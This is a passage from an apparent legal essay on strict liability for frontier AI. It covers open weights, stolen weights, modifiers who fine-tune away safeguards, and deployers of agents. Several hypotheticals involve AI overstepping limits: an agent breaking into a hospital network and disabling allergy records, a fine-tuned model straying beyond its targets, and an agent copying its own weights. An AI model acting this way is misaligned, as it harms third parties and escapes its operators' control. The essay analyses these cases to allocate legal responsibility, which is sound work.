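A catastrophe could also cause damage far exceeding the developer's assets. The developer would not pay for the excess, so strict liability gives it little reason to choose a safer form of release over a more profitable one.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer worth $5 billion and a possible catastrophe of $200 billion. It can buy one of three levels of safety. The two columns on strict liability and negligence work out what each would cost the developer, in millions of dollars, counting the safety measures and the expected damages:

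| Safety measures | Price | Risk that remains | Expected harm to others | Cost under strict liability | Cost under negligence, if "advanced" is reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 205 | 200 |

The developer buys the basic measures under strict liability, because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion, but it buys the advanced ones under negligence, because they free it from all liability.

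The public would be best off if the developer adopted the comprehensive measures, but neither rule would lead it to do so. If juries demanded them, the developer would have to spend another $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, so it would go back to the basic measures and accept the risk. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence gives the developer an incentive to do better, but on his own figures the incentive is too small to get it to take the most important step.

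The compulsory insurance that Weil proposes could help under either rule. An insurer that had to cover $50 billion would charge much more for publishing weights than for offering an API if it thought publishing was more dangerous, and the developer would pay the higher premium before any accident happened. It is doubtful that any insurer would write such a policy for weights that nobody can recall. If none would, the insurance requirement would amount to a ban on publishing.

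### Europe's exclusion for open-source software

The new European Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Posting such software on a public repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. The directive does apply if the supplier charges for the software, or asks in exchange for personal data that it uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not liable.

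How the directive's exemption for free and open-source software applies to weights is unclear. The recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. A developer that publishes only the weights, under a licence that forbids some uses, may not qualify. A large company that gives weights away to attract customers to its cloud service may not qualify either, because it is arguably acting commercially even though the download is free.

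The EU's AI Act also exempts open-source models from some duties, unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out that the definition of an open-source model remains ambiguous and study how developers might respond strategically to such exemptions. A company that wants the exemption has a reason to publish just enough to meet the definition.

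An American legislature could copy the European exclusion into a products statute without much harm, because the exclusion protects hobbyists whom it would be unreasonable to sue. Copying it into a rule about abnormally dangerous models would be a mistake, because a nonprofit's pathogen-design model is as dangerous as a company's, and few hobbyists can train a model that dangerous. A legislature that wants to protect small contributors can limit who counts as a developer.

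### Whether weights are protected speech

A developer sued for publishing weights will probably rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including court awards of damages. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The developer would argue that the same reasoning covers weights, which researchers download and study.

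This defence could be a particular problem for strict liability. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not make publishers strictly liable for defamation. If publishing weights is fully protected speech, a court might require fault for that too.

One reply is that weights are not much like source code. People write source code partly for other people to read, while an algorithm produces weights, and nobody can read ideas in them. Researchers learn from weights, but they also learn from bacteria, and a law on dangerous bacteria doesn't restrict speech. The reply is less convincing when researchers publish weights to show that a new training method works.

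Even if weights are speech, a liability rule could still be defended as regulating what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted the program's function, not anything it expressed. A liability rule limited to models that can carry out an attack, and to the resulting injuries, would also target function. The rule would be harder to defend if it imposed liability because a model gave advice or expressed opinions.

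The case law on books fits this distinction. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court refused to apply strict products liability to the ideas in the book. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be treated like the charts. Published weights that run an agent look more like a chart than an encyclopedia, though no court appears to have decided the question.

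A drafter can reduce the constitutional risk by attaching liability to training instead, because the rule would then cover published copies without singling out publication. A developer could still challenge the rule for making publication more expensive, but a court would find it harder to describe as a penalty on speech.

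## Stolen and leaked model weights

Suppose a developer trains a model that can design pathogens, decides never to release it, and keeps the weights on its own servers. A thief copies them and uses the model to start an outbreak. If strict liability covers only release, the victims have to prove the developer was negligent. If it covers training, the developer is strictly liable because it made the model. A legislature could also impose strict liability for storing the weights, much as courts in some states do for storing explosives. That rule could apply to a company that did not train the model, such as one that bought it from a bankrupt developer.

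### Explosives in Alaska and anthrax in Florida

The closest precedent is the Supreme Court of Alaska's *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978). Du Pont leased a storage building for explosives outside Anchorage, and Yukon Equipment ran it. One night in December 1973, four young men broke in and set off about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings within two miles and some farther away. The companies argued that the thieves' crime relieved them of liability, but the court held the companies strictly liable.

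Under Alaska law, a crime breaks the causal chain only if, looking back, the result seems highly extraordinary. Thieves had broken into the companies' storage buildings at least six times before, and the companies knew it. An explosion was also the harm that makes storing explosives dangerous. The judges reasoned that a business that creates an unusual risk for its own benefit should bear the loss, rather than neighbours who have no other connection with it.

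A developer could distinguish this case on three grounds. First, the explosives went off where the companies stored them, and the court did not decide who would have been liable if the thieves had blown up a bank in another town. Someone who steals weights will nearly always use them elsewhere. Second, the court did not apply the six factors of section 520 because more than a century of decisions had settled the question for explosives. There are no such decisions on weights, so a judge would have to apply the factors. Third, the court noted that some states, including Colorado and New Mexico, impose strict liability for stored explosives only if the site was unsuitable, and a well-guarded data centre is probably a suitable place to store weights.

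The Supreme Court of Florida's *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc* (2008) is closer to the case of stolen weights because it concerned a theft followed by harm somewhere else. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to a media company in Florida, and an employee, Robert Stevens, inhaled it and died. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the anthrax came from their laboratories and that samples had been missing from an army laboratory as early as 1992. A federal appeals court asked the Florida court whether such a laboratory owes the general public a duty of care.

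The court held that a laboratory that handles extremely dangerous materials must take reasonable care to keep other people from intercepting and spreading them, and that this duty grows with the risk. It assumed the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the anthrax came from either defendant.

*Stevens* is a negligence case. The widow had conceded that she could not bring a strict liability claim against the government, which argued that Congress had never waived federal immunity from such claims. One judge dissented because he thought the rule on ultrahazardous activities should decide the case. On his reading, that rule protected only people whom the laboratory should have recognised as likely to be harmed, not the general public, so strict liability would have helped fewer people than negligence did.

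Ramakrishnan relies on *Stevens* for his view that negligence law covers stolen weights. He writes that courts sometimes excuse a defendant from the duty of care when a criminal did the harm, but often refuse to when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable.

### How weights differ from explosives

Without a statute, a plaintiff would have more trouble bringing a strict liability claim over stored weights than over stored explosives. The first Restatement, published in 1938, treated storing explosives as ultrahazardous because no precaution could make it reasonably certain that they would not explode, and they can explode without being stolen. Weights on a disconnected drive will never hurt anyone by themselves. The danger of storing them comes almost entirely from people who might take them. The test in section 20 is whether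 danger remains when everyone takes reasonable care, so under a literal reading a thief's crime wouldn't count.

In other respects, stolen weights are worse than stolen dynamite. Copying weights leaves the original intact, so the developer may not notice the theft for months, if ever. The thief can run the model as often as he likes and give copies to any number of people, and the police can't recover them all. Dynamite goes missing when it is stolen, and each stick can be used only once. Anthrax is a better comparison, because a thief can grow a small sample into a larger supply while the laboratory's stock looks much the same.

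A developer whose weights are copied still has a working model, so its commercial reason to guard them depends largely on who might take them. It has a strong reason to keep them from a rival, but a weaker one to keep them from a terrorist group, which won't compete for its customers. When such a group steals the weights, most of the loss falls on strangers, which is an argument for making the developer liable.

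### What is known about thefts and security

The best-known leak involved Meta's LLaMA model. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within weeks people were sharing them freely online. Giving copies to so many outsiders was arguably a release, so a liability rule for weight release might cover a case like this without a separate rule on how developers store weights.

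Few thefts of model weights have become public, according to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The story is about letters Representative Ro Khanna sent to five AI companies in autumn 2026, asking about every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their weights. The short list of known thefts is only weak evidence of good security, because a theft can go unnoticed and a company that notices one may prefer not to announce it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the incentive to steal is also growing as models become more powerful and more expensive to build.

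The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two lesser breaches. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. They could apparently use the model, but nothing in the article suggests that they obtained its weights. This difference matters for a storage rule because Anthropic could still cut them off.

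*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, provided the usual vocabulary for this subject. It identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, covers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and defines five security levels. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. The company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, has published a summary under the same title.

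Estimates of developers' current security levels are rough. The newsletter puts the leading companies at about level 3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate that most were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. If either is right, a determined state could probably steal the weights of most frontier models.

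Anthropic has been unusually open about which attackers it plans for. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post, quotes an earlier version of the company's safety policy, which covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and less targeted state hacking. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whereas it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

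The company's 2026 policy is stricter. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, security must now protect against insider threats, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. It names RAND's level 4 as the standard. The recommendation doesn't show that Anthropic has reached that level, but a plaintiff could still cite it to argue that weaker security was unreasonable.

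### Insiders, deliveries and copying through outputs

Strict liability would make a difference when an insider steals the weights. Suppose a senior engineer with legitimate access spends a year planning a theft that no ordinary control would have caught. A jury might well find that the developer acted reasonably, especially if other developers had no better protection. People harmed by the stolen model would then recover nothing in negligence. They would recover from the developer under a rule of strict liability for storing weights, provided the rule covers theft by people who were allowed to use the weights but not to take them.

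Weights can also be stolen when a developer sends them to someone else. If a thief intercepts them in transit, the sender is the natural defendant. After delivery, the developer and the recipient each hold a copy, and the recipient controls the one that a thief targeting it would most likely take. A private tester could share liability with the developer, or the developer alone could be strictly liable, as suggested earlier for outside evaluators.

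A government laboratory is a harder case. If the widow in *Stevens* was right to concede the point, victims can't bring a strict liability claim against the United States, and a state legislature can't change that. Keeping the developer strictly liable would give victims a defendant, but the developer can't inspect a classified network or decide who works there, so it would be paying for security failures it couldn't prevent. It seems fairer to end the developer's strict liability on delivery and leave victims with a negligence claim against the government, the kind the Florida judges allowed to go forward.

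A rival can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report published in November, concluded that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. According to the report, as described in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, some developers collected the answers through fraudulent accounts and networks that hid their identities.

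A storage rule shouldn't apply when a rival trains its own model on the answers of a developer's model. The original weights never leave the developer's servers, and the rival does its own training and makes its own decisions about safeguards. The developer's part was offering access to the public, so any liability belongs under a rule on public deployment. It would also be very hard to prove how much of a dangerous ability came from the copied answers and how much from the rival's own work.

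### Whether the victim of a theft should pay

A developer whose weights are stolen is the victim of a crime, and it may have spent heavily to prevent it. It can fairly object that the thief should pay. But the thief may never be caught or may have no money, and the loss then has to fall either on the business that created the risk or on people who had nothing to do with it. The Alaska judges chose the business. Their choice is persuasive when the developer keeps a dangerous model for its own profit, but less so when it holds the model only because a government asked for tests.

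Supporters of a storage rule would add that it makes developers spend more on security. With invented figures, suppose that stolen weights would lead to $2 billion of damage:

| Security | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of theft and misuse | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | $20 million | 2% | $40 million | $60 million |
| Improved | $35 million | 1% | $20 million | $55 million |

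Under strict liability the developer pays for both its security and the damage, so it buys the improved security. Under negligence the result depends on how the jury judges care. A jury with these figures would call the present security careless, because spending another $15 million prevents $20 million of expected damage, and the developer would then improve its security under either rule. But if the jury thinks a company is careful when it does what its competitors do, the developer can keep its present security and owe nothing.

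The case for strict liability therefore depends on how well courts can judge computer security, and there are reasons to doubt that they can judge it well. Developers keep the details of their security secret, partly because attackers could use them. Victims may never learn how the thief got in. Even if they prove that one protection was missing, the developer can reply that a skilled attacker would have got past it anyway. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer's security was inadequate or that better security would have stopped the theft.

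Strict liability is much less useful against an attacker whom no company could keep out. Extra spending on locks and monitoring may then achieve little, and liability mainly moves the loss from the victims to the developer. But the developer can still keep fewer copies, give fewer people access, or delete an old model it no longer needs. A negligence jury is unlikely to spend much time on whether a company should have deleted a model, while a developer that pays for every theft has a reason to consider deleting it.

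A legislature could exempt developers from liability for thefts by foreign states. But attackers hide their identities, and every developer would have a reason to blame a government. A developer claiming the exemption should therefore have to prove that a foreign state stole the weights.

Strict liability gives a developer a reason not to look for intrusions, so the statute should require developers to keep access logs and promptly report any theft. Reporting can't recover the stolen copies, but it gives other people time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the stolen model can attack.

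### Wording a storage clause

A clause that says only "possessing the weights of a frontier model" would be too broad. After a leak, everyone who downloaded a copy would possess the weights, including students who never ran them. The older legal language is too narrow. The 1938 Restatement made a person liable for the "unpreventable miscarriage" of an ultrahazardous activity, and a developer could argue that better security would have prevented the theft. It also protected only people whom the defendant should have recognised as likely to be harmed, and the dissenting judge in Florida relied on that limit to leave out the general public. A clause could avoid these problems like this:

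> A person that decides who may access a frontier model's non-public weights is strictly liable if a copy leaves its control without its permission. It is liable to anyone who suffers bodily injury or property damage because someone runs that copy, a further copy made from it, or a modified version of either. It is liable even if taking or using the copy was a crime.

"Leaves its control" covers weights taken by an outside hacker or a disloyal employee, and weights uploaded by accident. It also covers an agent that copies its own weights to another computer, which a clause about "theft" might miss. The definition of "keeping" is meant to make the developer liable rather than the company that rents it servers. A clause limited to named capabilities would be easier to defend than one covering every frontier model, for the same reasons that apply to published weights.

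The drafter would need another sentence on deliveries. It might keep the sender liable for a copy it gives to a private tester, but not for one that a government agency has received.

| How the copy or ability gets out | Rule on release | Rule on training | Storage clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider breaks in | Not covered | Developer pays | Keeper pays |
| An employee takes a copy | Not covered | Developer pays | Keeper pays |
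| A thief intercepts a delivery | Not covered | Developer pays | Sender pays |
| A private tester loses its copy | Covered only if the delivery was a release | Developer pays | Sender pays |
| A rival trains on the model's answers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A storage clause should accompany a rule on release or training, because a developer could avoid a storage clause alone by publishing the weights. If the law has a rule on training, a storage clause adds little unless the company storing the weights is not the developer. The most likely such company is one that bought a finished model, and a sentence treating the buyer as the developer would cover it.

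## Fine-tuners and other modifiers

Someone who downloads a model's weights, or fine-tunes the model through an API, can turn it into something its developer never tested. A strict liability statute has to specify whether the developer, the modifier or both must pay if the altered version hurts people. Suppose a small firm removes the safeguards from a published model that can design pathogens, then posts the altered model online, and a criminal uses it to start an outbreak. The rule that seems right for that case may not seem right for a well-intentioned modifier who makes a mistake.

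### How people alter models, and how little it can take

In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier trains the model to imitate examples of good answers to requests, written by people or by another model. If the examples show compliance with dangerous requests, this can undo the developer's safeguards. Further reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's attempts, so it can produce skills that nobody demonstrated.

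Distillation trains a second model on the first model's answers, without changing the first model's weights. The ARCH Act counts the first model's developer as part of the chain of development, whether or not that developer agreed to the distillation. If a rival used fraudulent accounts to copy a model's abilities, the defrauded developer could be strictly liable for a catastrophe caused by the copy, unless its contribution was too remote. A drafter who borrows this text should limit it to distillation that the developer allowed.

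People can also change what a model does without training it, by giving it new standing instructions, tools or more computing power for each answer. Ramakrishnan mentions a system that combines a language model with chemistry tools and can plan and carry out the synthesis of various compounds from fairly open-ended instructions. Because the weights stay the same, a simpler statute would treat whoever adds the tools as running the model and reserve "modifier" for people who change weights.

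Even changing the weights can take very little compute. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a model with one trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a modifier fine-tunes all of those parameters on ten million tokens, about as much text as a hundred books. That takes

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or one five-millionth of the original amount. On H100 chips at 50 per cent utilisation, the original run would occupy 25,000 chips for about nine months, and the fine-tuning would occupy 64 chips for about half an hour. The ten million tokens are an assumption, and removing a particular model's safeguards might take far more. But even a change that used 10²³ FLOP would need only one three-thousandth of the original compute.

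### Three ways to assign liability

**Only the original developer is liable.** The developer pays for the outbreak, although it never removed any safeguards. That is defensible because the developer gave the model the ability to design pathogens, chose to publish it, and probably has more money than the small firm. Liability would also give the developer a strong reason to look for safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

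A developer-only rule is much harder to defend when the modifier makes a mistake. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer gives a university a copy of its newest model's weights, and the university negligently fine-tunes the copy to diagnose rare diseases. A patient then gets a wrong diagnosis. Under a developer-only rule the developer pays, and it would pay even if the university had been careful. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be negligent.

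He argues that such a rule would discourage developers from sharing models for good purposes. The developer of a narrow model has to anticipate mistakes in one field, but a general-purpose model can be adapted to almost any field, so its developer can't foresee most of the mistakes or easily insure against them. This is a good argument about the university, but it is weak where safeguards are concerned, because every developer that publishes weights can foresee that somebody will try to remove the safeguards.

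Ramakrishnan has doubts even there. He thinks it much less clear that the original developer should pay if someone downloads a model, fine-tunes away its safeguards against defamation and reposts it, because such claims might make open-source development prohibitively expensive. Defamation claims could be numerous, but a statute limited to a few abilities that could cause catastrophes would exclude them.

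**The modifier replaces the developer as the liable party once the change is substantial.** Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has taken a similar position, arguing that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers owe nothing for misuse or modification of their models indefensible.

If the change counts as substantial, the university pays for its own mistake. That seems right, although under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. But the small firm becomes the only strictly liable defendant for the outbreak, and it could never pay the damages. The developer would escape liability because someone else made the change, even though it knew strangers would make such changes. It might arrange for a friendly company to make the change, so the statute would have to treat companies under common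 control as one.

**Both are liable.** The victims of the outbreak can then collect from the developer if the firm has no money, and the firm still has a reason not to strip the safeguards. A patient misdiagnosed by the university's model could also sue either party. But a developer that expects to pay for a university's mistakes will hesitate to share its weights, even if it has a right to recover the money from the university afterwards.

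None of these rules handles both cases well. The second comes closest if "substantial" covers the university's change and excludes the firm's. But the amount of compute won't distinguish them, because both changes may use very little.

### Valves, asbestos and sound components

Products liability already has a rule that spares the makers of sound components. The California Supreme Court's *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012) concerned valves and fittings on Navy ships, which their makers had designed for use with asbestos packing, gaskets and insulation. Years later, people who had served on the ships became ill. The court held that a company doesn't have to pay, under either strict liability or negligence, when a product that someone else made does the harm. It allowed two exceptions: one where the company's own product was a substantial cause of the injury, and one where the company played a substantial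 part in bringing about a dangerous combination of the two products. Ramakrishnan quotes the court's doubt that manufacturers could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of every product that someone might use with theirs.

This reasoning protects the developer in the university case, because the model it supplied was sound and the university's fine-tuning caused the wrong diagnosis. The developer might lose that protection under the second exception if its engineers had helped plan the fine-tuning.

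The developer of the pathogen model would have more trouble. The firm removed some refusals, but the model learned how to design a pathogen in its original training, so the developer's own product arguably contributed substantially to the harm. The developer would reply that a model with working safeguards is as sound as a valve without asbestos, but that comparison is weak because a valve doesn't cause asbestos disease by itself. The model could already design pathogens, and only its safeguards kept it from doing so.

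A developer could cite *O'Neil* to show that courts hesitate to make suppliers pay for other people's additions, but the case would not directly decide a claim under the activity rule, which doesn't depend on whether the model was defective. A legislature that wants to keep the component rule for modified models should write it into the statute.

### Tests of a substantial change

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the best-known numerical test for when a modifier becomes the "provider" of the modified model and takes on duties under the AI Act. In principle, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

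For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is therefore 10²⁶ FLOP, which is on the scale of California's frontier threshold. A modifier who removed the model's safeguards with 10²³ FLOP would use only a thousandth of that compute, and so would not count as a provider under the test.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the line is a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the line at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is 10²³ FLOP, which comes from the guidelines and not from the Act. The safeguard removal is still well below the line for a model with systemic risk. But a modifier that used 10²⁵ FLOP on the same large model would be a provider only if it didn't know the original's compute, which is an odd basis for deciding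 who compensates the victims of an accident.

The European Commission chose a relative test because the compute needed for a given change grows with the number of parameters, so a fixed figure would catch modest changes to large models and miss bigger changes to small ones. It also wanted to spare most modifiers. In its FAQ, the Commission explains that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, that the guidelines are not legally binding, and that they apply only to the AI Act. A test can reasonably ignore small changes when it allocates paperwork, but not when it assigns liability, because a small change may be enough for a criminal's purposes.

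A threshold of one third of the original training compute applies to each modifier separately. Four companies could therefore modify a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original compute, and together use as much as the original run without any of them reaching the threshold. The statute would have to specify whether to add their compute together.

Under the new European Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't set their own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

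Removing safeguards increases the risk, but the change is not substantial if the developer's risk assessment foresaw it. The perverse result is that a developer that left the danger out of its assessment could argue that the modifier is now the manufacturer. The directive also gives a modifier a defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This works for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but fine-tuning can shift every weight in a model slightly, so it may be impossible to identify an unaffected part.

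The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill deals better with developers that failed to anticipate foreseeable modifications. Its exception for a "substantial alteration" covers only a change to the model's capabilities, behaviour or risk profile that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen and that is the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning doesn't qualify, and neither does any change the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". The developer has to prove that the exception applies.

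| Test | Removing safeguards with 10²³ FLOP | The university's diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: more than a third of the original compute | Not substantial | Almost certainly not substantial |
| Rhode Island's 2025 bill: at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | Not substantial | Almost certainly not substantial |
| European directive: an unforeseen change that adds to the danger | Not substantial if the developer's risk assessment foresaw it | Depends on whether the assessment foresaw medical use |
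| Future of Life Institute's product bill | Not substantial, because the developer should have expected it | Probably not substantial, if the fine-tuning was routine |

The bill's test has the right effect on safeguards because the developer remains the manufacturer when someone modifies its published weights in an obvious way, such as by removing the safeguards. Victims must still prove a defect, but the court must consider how well the safeguards resisted removal through fine-tuning and whether the developer tested this before publishing. The university's developer also remains the manufacturer of its model, but it is liable only if that model was defective.

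### Small modifiers under the ARCH Act

The firm that stripped the safeguards might be liable under the product bill because it controls its altered copy. The bill defines a frontier developer as someone who has carried out a very large training run or who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act requires both conditions, so it excludes the firm, which has not carried out such a training run. A large AI company that made the same change would be strictly liable under the Act.

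There are good reasons to exempt small modifiers from strict liability. According to the Act's findings, downstream companies cannot absorb or insure against a catastrophe, and they have limited ability to test the models they build on. Strict liability would deter careful companies from adapting models for ordinary purposes, while a firm with no assets would lose little by ignoring it. Victims could still sue in negligence, and a jury would probably find it careless to publish a pathogen model without its safeguards.

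But some modifiers outside the Act are wealthy. A large bank or defence contractor may have billions of dollars without ever having trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The exemption also rests on the assumption that victims can recover damages from the original developer. If a foreign company published the weights and has no assets in the United States, a wealthy American modifier may be the only defendant worth suing, and its victims would have to prove it was negligent.

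A modifier may also be careful and still cause serious harm. Suppose a security company fine-tunes a published model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks. The training unexpectedly makes the model less likely to stay within its assigned targets, careful testing doesn't reveal this, and the model disables equipment at a hospital that isn't a client. It is possible that nobody was negligent. Under the ARCH Act, the security company would owe nothing, and the original developer would have to pay if the harm was on the catastrophic scale and reasonably foreseeable.

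### Dividing liability by the source of the danger

A drafter could avoid measuring how large a change was by asking where the dangerous ability came from:

The developer of a frontier model remains strictly liable for harm caused by a modified version if the original, with its safeguards switched off, already had the dangerous ability that caused the harm. Anyone who deliberately removes a frontier model's safeguards, or deliberately gives it such an ability, and supplies the modified model to others is strictly liable whether or not the developer is.

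The statute would list the dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens and breaking into protected networks. Both the developer and the small firm would pay for the outbreak. Only the developer would be strictly liable to the hospital, because the original model could already attack networks and the security company didn't mean to weaken the model's limits. A wrong diagnosis involves none of the listed abilities, so the patient would have a negligence claim against the university but no strict liability claim against anyone.

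An expert could often determine whether the original model had the ability by giving the original and modified versions the same task with the safeguards off. The result would be less clear if the original could do most of the task and the modifier's training supplied the last step. In that case, the original developer should have to prove that its model lacked the ability, because the developer has the test records and knows the model best.

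"Supplies the result to others" should include posting a small file containing only the changes to the weights, which anyone can apply to their own copy of the original model. The phrase excludes a researcher who removes safeguards to study them and keeps the altered model private. It also excludes a criminal who makes the change for his own use, but he is already liable for what he does with the model.

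## Businesses that run AI agents, and the providers of computing power

A business can run an agent without altering the model. Suppose a debt-collection company buys access to a model through an API, connects it to a web browser and an e-mail account, and tells it to find people who have moved house. The agent breaks into a hospital's network to look for addresses and disables the allergy records, and a patient dies after getting the wrong drug. The developer trained the model and a cloud company supplied the computers, but only the collection company gave the agent this task.

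### The deployer as the person who carries on the activity

The activity rule traditionally applies to the person who uses the dangerous thing. Section 20, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, imposes liability on "an actor who carries on" the activity. In blasting, that actor is the crew, not the maker of the dynamite. With an AI agent, it seems to be the deployer, which chooses the agent's task, its tools and what it may do without approval.

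Those choices greatly affect safety. The collection company could have limited the agent to public websites, required an employee to approve each login attempt, or not used an agent at all. Strict liability would give it a reason to consider these options even where a jury would not have found its decision careless.

But a deployer often can't inspect the model it is running. If it uses an API, it doesn't have the weights or the training records, and the developer may switch to a new version at any time. The deployer can try the agent on sample tasks, but an agent that behaves well on 500 of them may still do something strange on the next. A blasting crew knows much more about its explosives than such a deployer knows about its agent. The ARCH Act exempts deployers partly because they can do so little to test the models.

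### How common agents are

Agents are also spreading, which makes strict liability for running them harder to defend under the common-usage test. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites Census Bureau data showing that 22 per cent of American businesses were using AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since the start of the year. The figure covers AI of every kind, including older voice-recognition software, so the share running agents is presumably much smaller. In a February survey, about half of the businesses that used AI appeared not to use it for any specified task.

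Larger businesses are more likely to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use it. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18 per cent of all firms were using AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by number of employees. A court would have to decide which of these numbers matters, since neither Restatement has a rule for counting people who work for a company.

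The best-known figures on agents come from a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12 per cent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in IT, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. More than a third of the 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, so the survey probably overstates how much ordinary businesses use agents.

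Running an agent is still less common than driving, and a judge could call it uncommon today, but it may become common. A legislature could then drop the common-usage requirement, as Shavell recommends. If each agent carries a small risk, the total harm grows as more businesses run them.

### Frontend and backend operators

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission distinguished two kinds of operator in its report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. A frontend operator mainly decides on the use of a technology and benefits from it, while a backend operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support. For some technologies that could cause significant harm in public places, the group recommended strict liability for whichever operator had more control over the risk.

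The collection company is a frontend operator, and a developer that runs and updates the model behind an API is a backend operator. Which of them has more control depends on the accident. If the agent broke into the hospital because the company had told it to get the addresses at any cost, the company probably had more control. If an update had made the model more aggressive overnight, the developer did. The victims might not know which happened until they sued somebody and saw the records.

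The control test could also let a developer escape this form of liability by publishing a model's weights and ending support for them. There may then be no backend operator left, and the deployer who downloaded the model has all the control. This is the opposite of what a drafter worried about open weights would want.

The European Parliament chose a simpler rule in October 2020. It asked the Commission to propose a law making both operators of a high-risk AI system jointly and severally liable without proof of fault, so victims would not have had to find out which operator had more control. But the Parliament wanted to cap compensation for death and injury at €2 million per incident, so if an accident killed 100 people, their families would have received about €20,000 each. The Commission never proposed such a law. It proposed a fault-based directive in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025.

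### California's bar on blaming the agent

In California, a deployer can no longer argue in its defense that the agent, and not the company, decided to enter the hospital's network. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Those verbs correspond closely to developers, modifiers and deployers.

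The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case in which a defendant won with such an argument, but it describes one in which Air Canada tried. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about $812.

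AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable. A plaintiff in California still has to prove negligence or some other claim, and the defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that an earlier version would exclude such evidence, and the legislature amended the bill to clarify that defendants can offer it.

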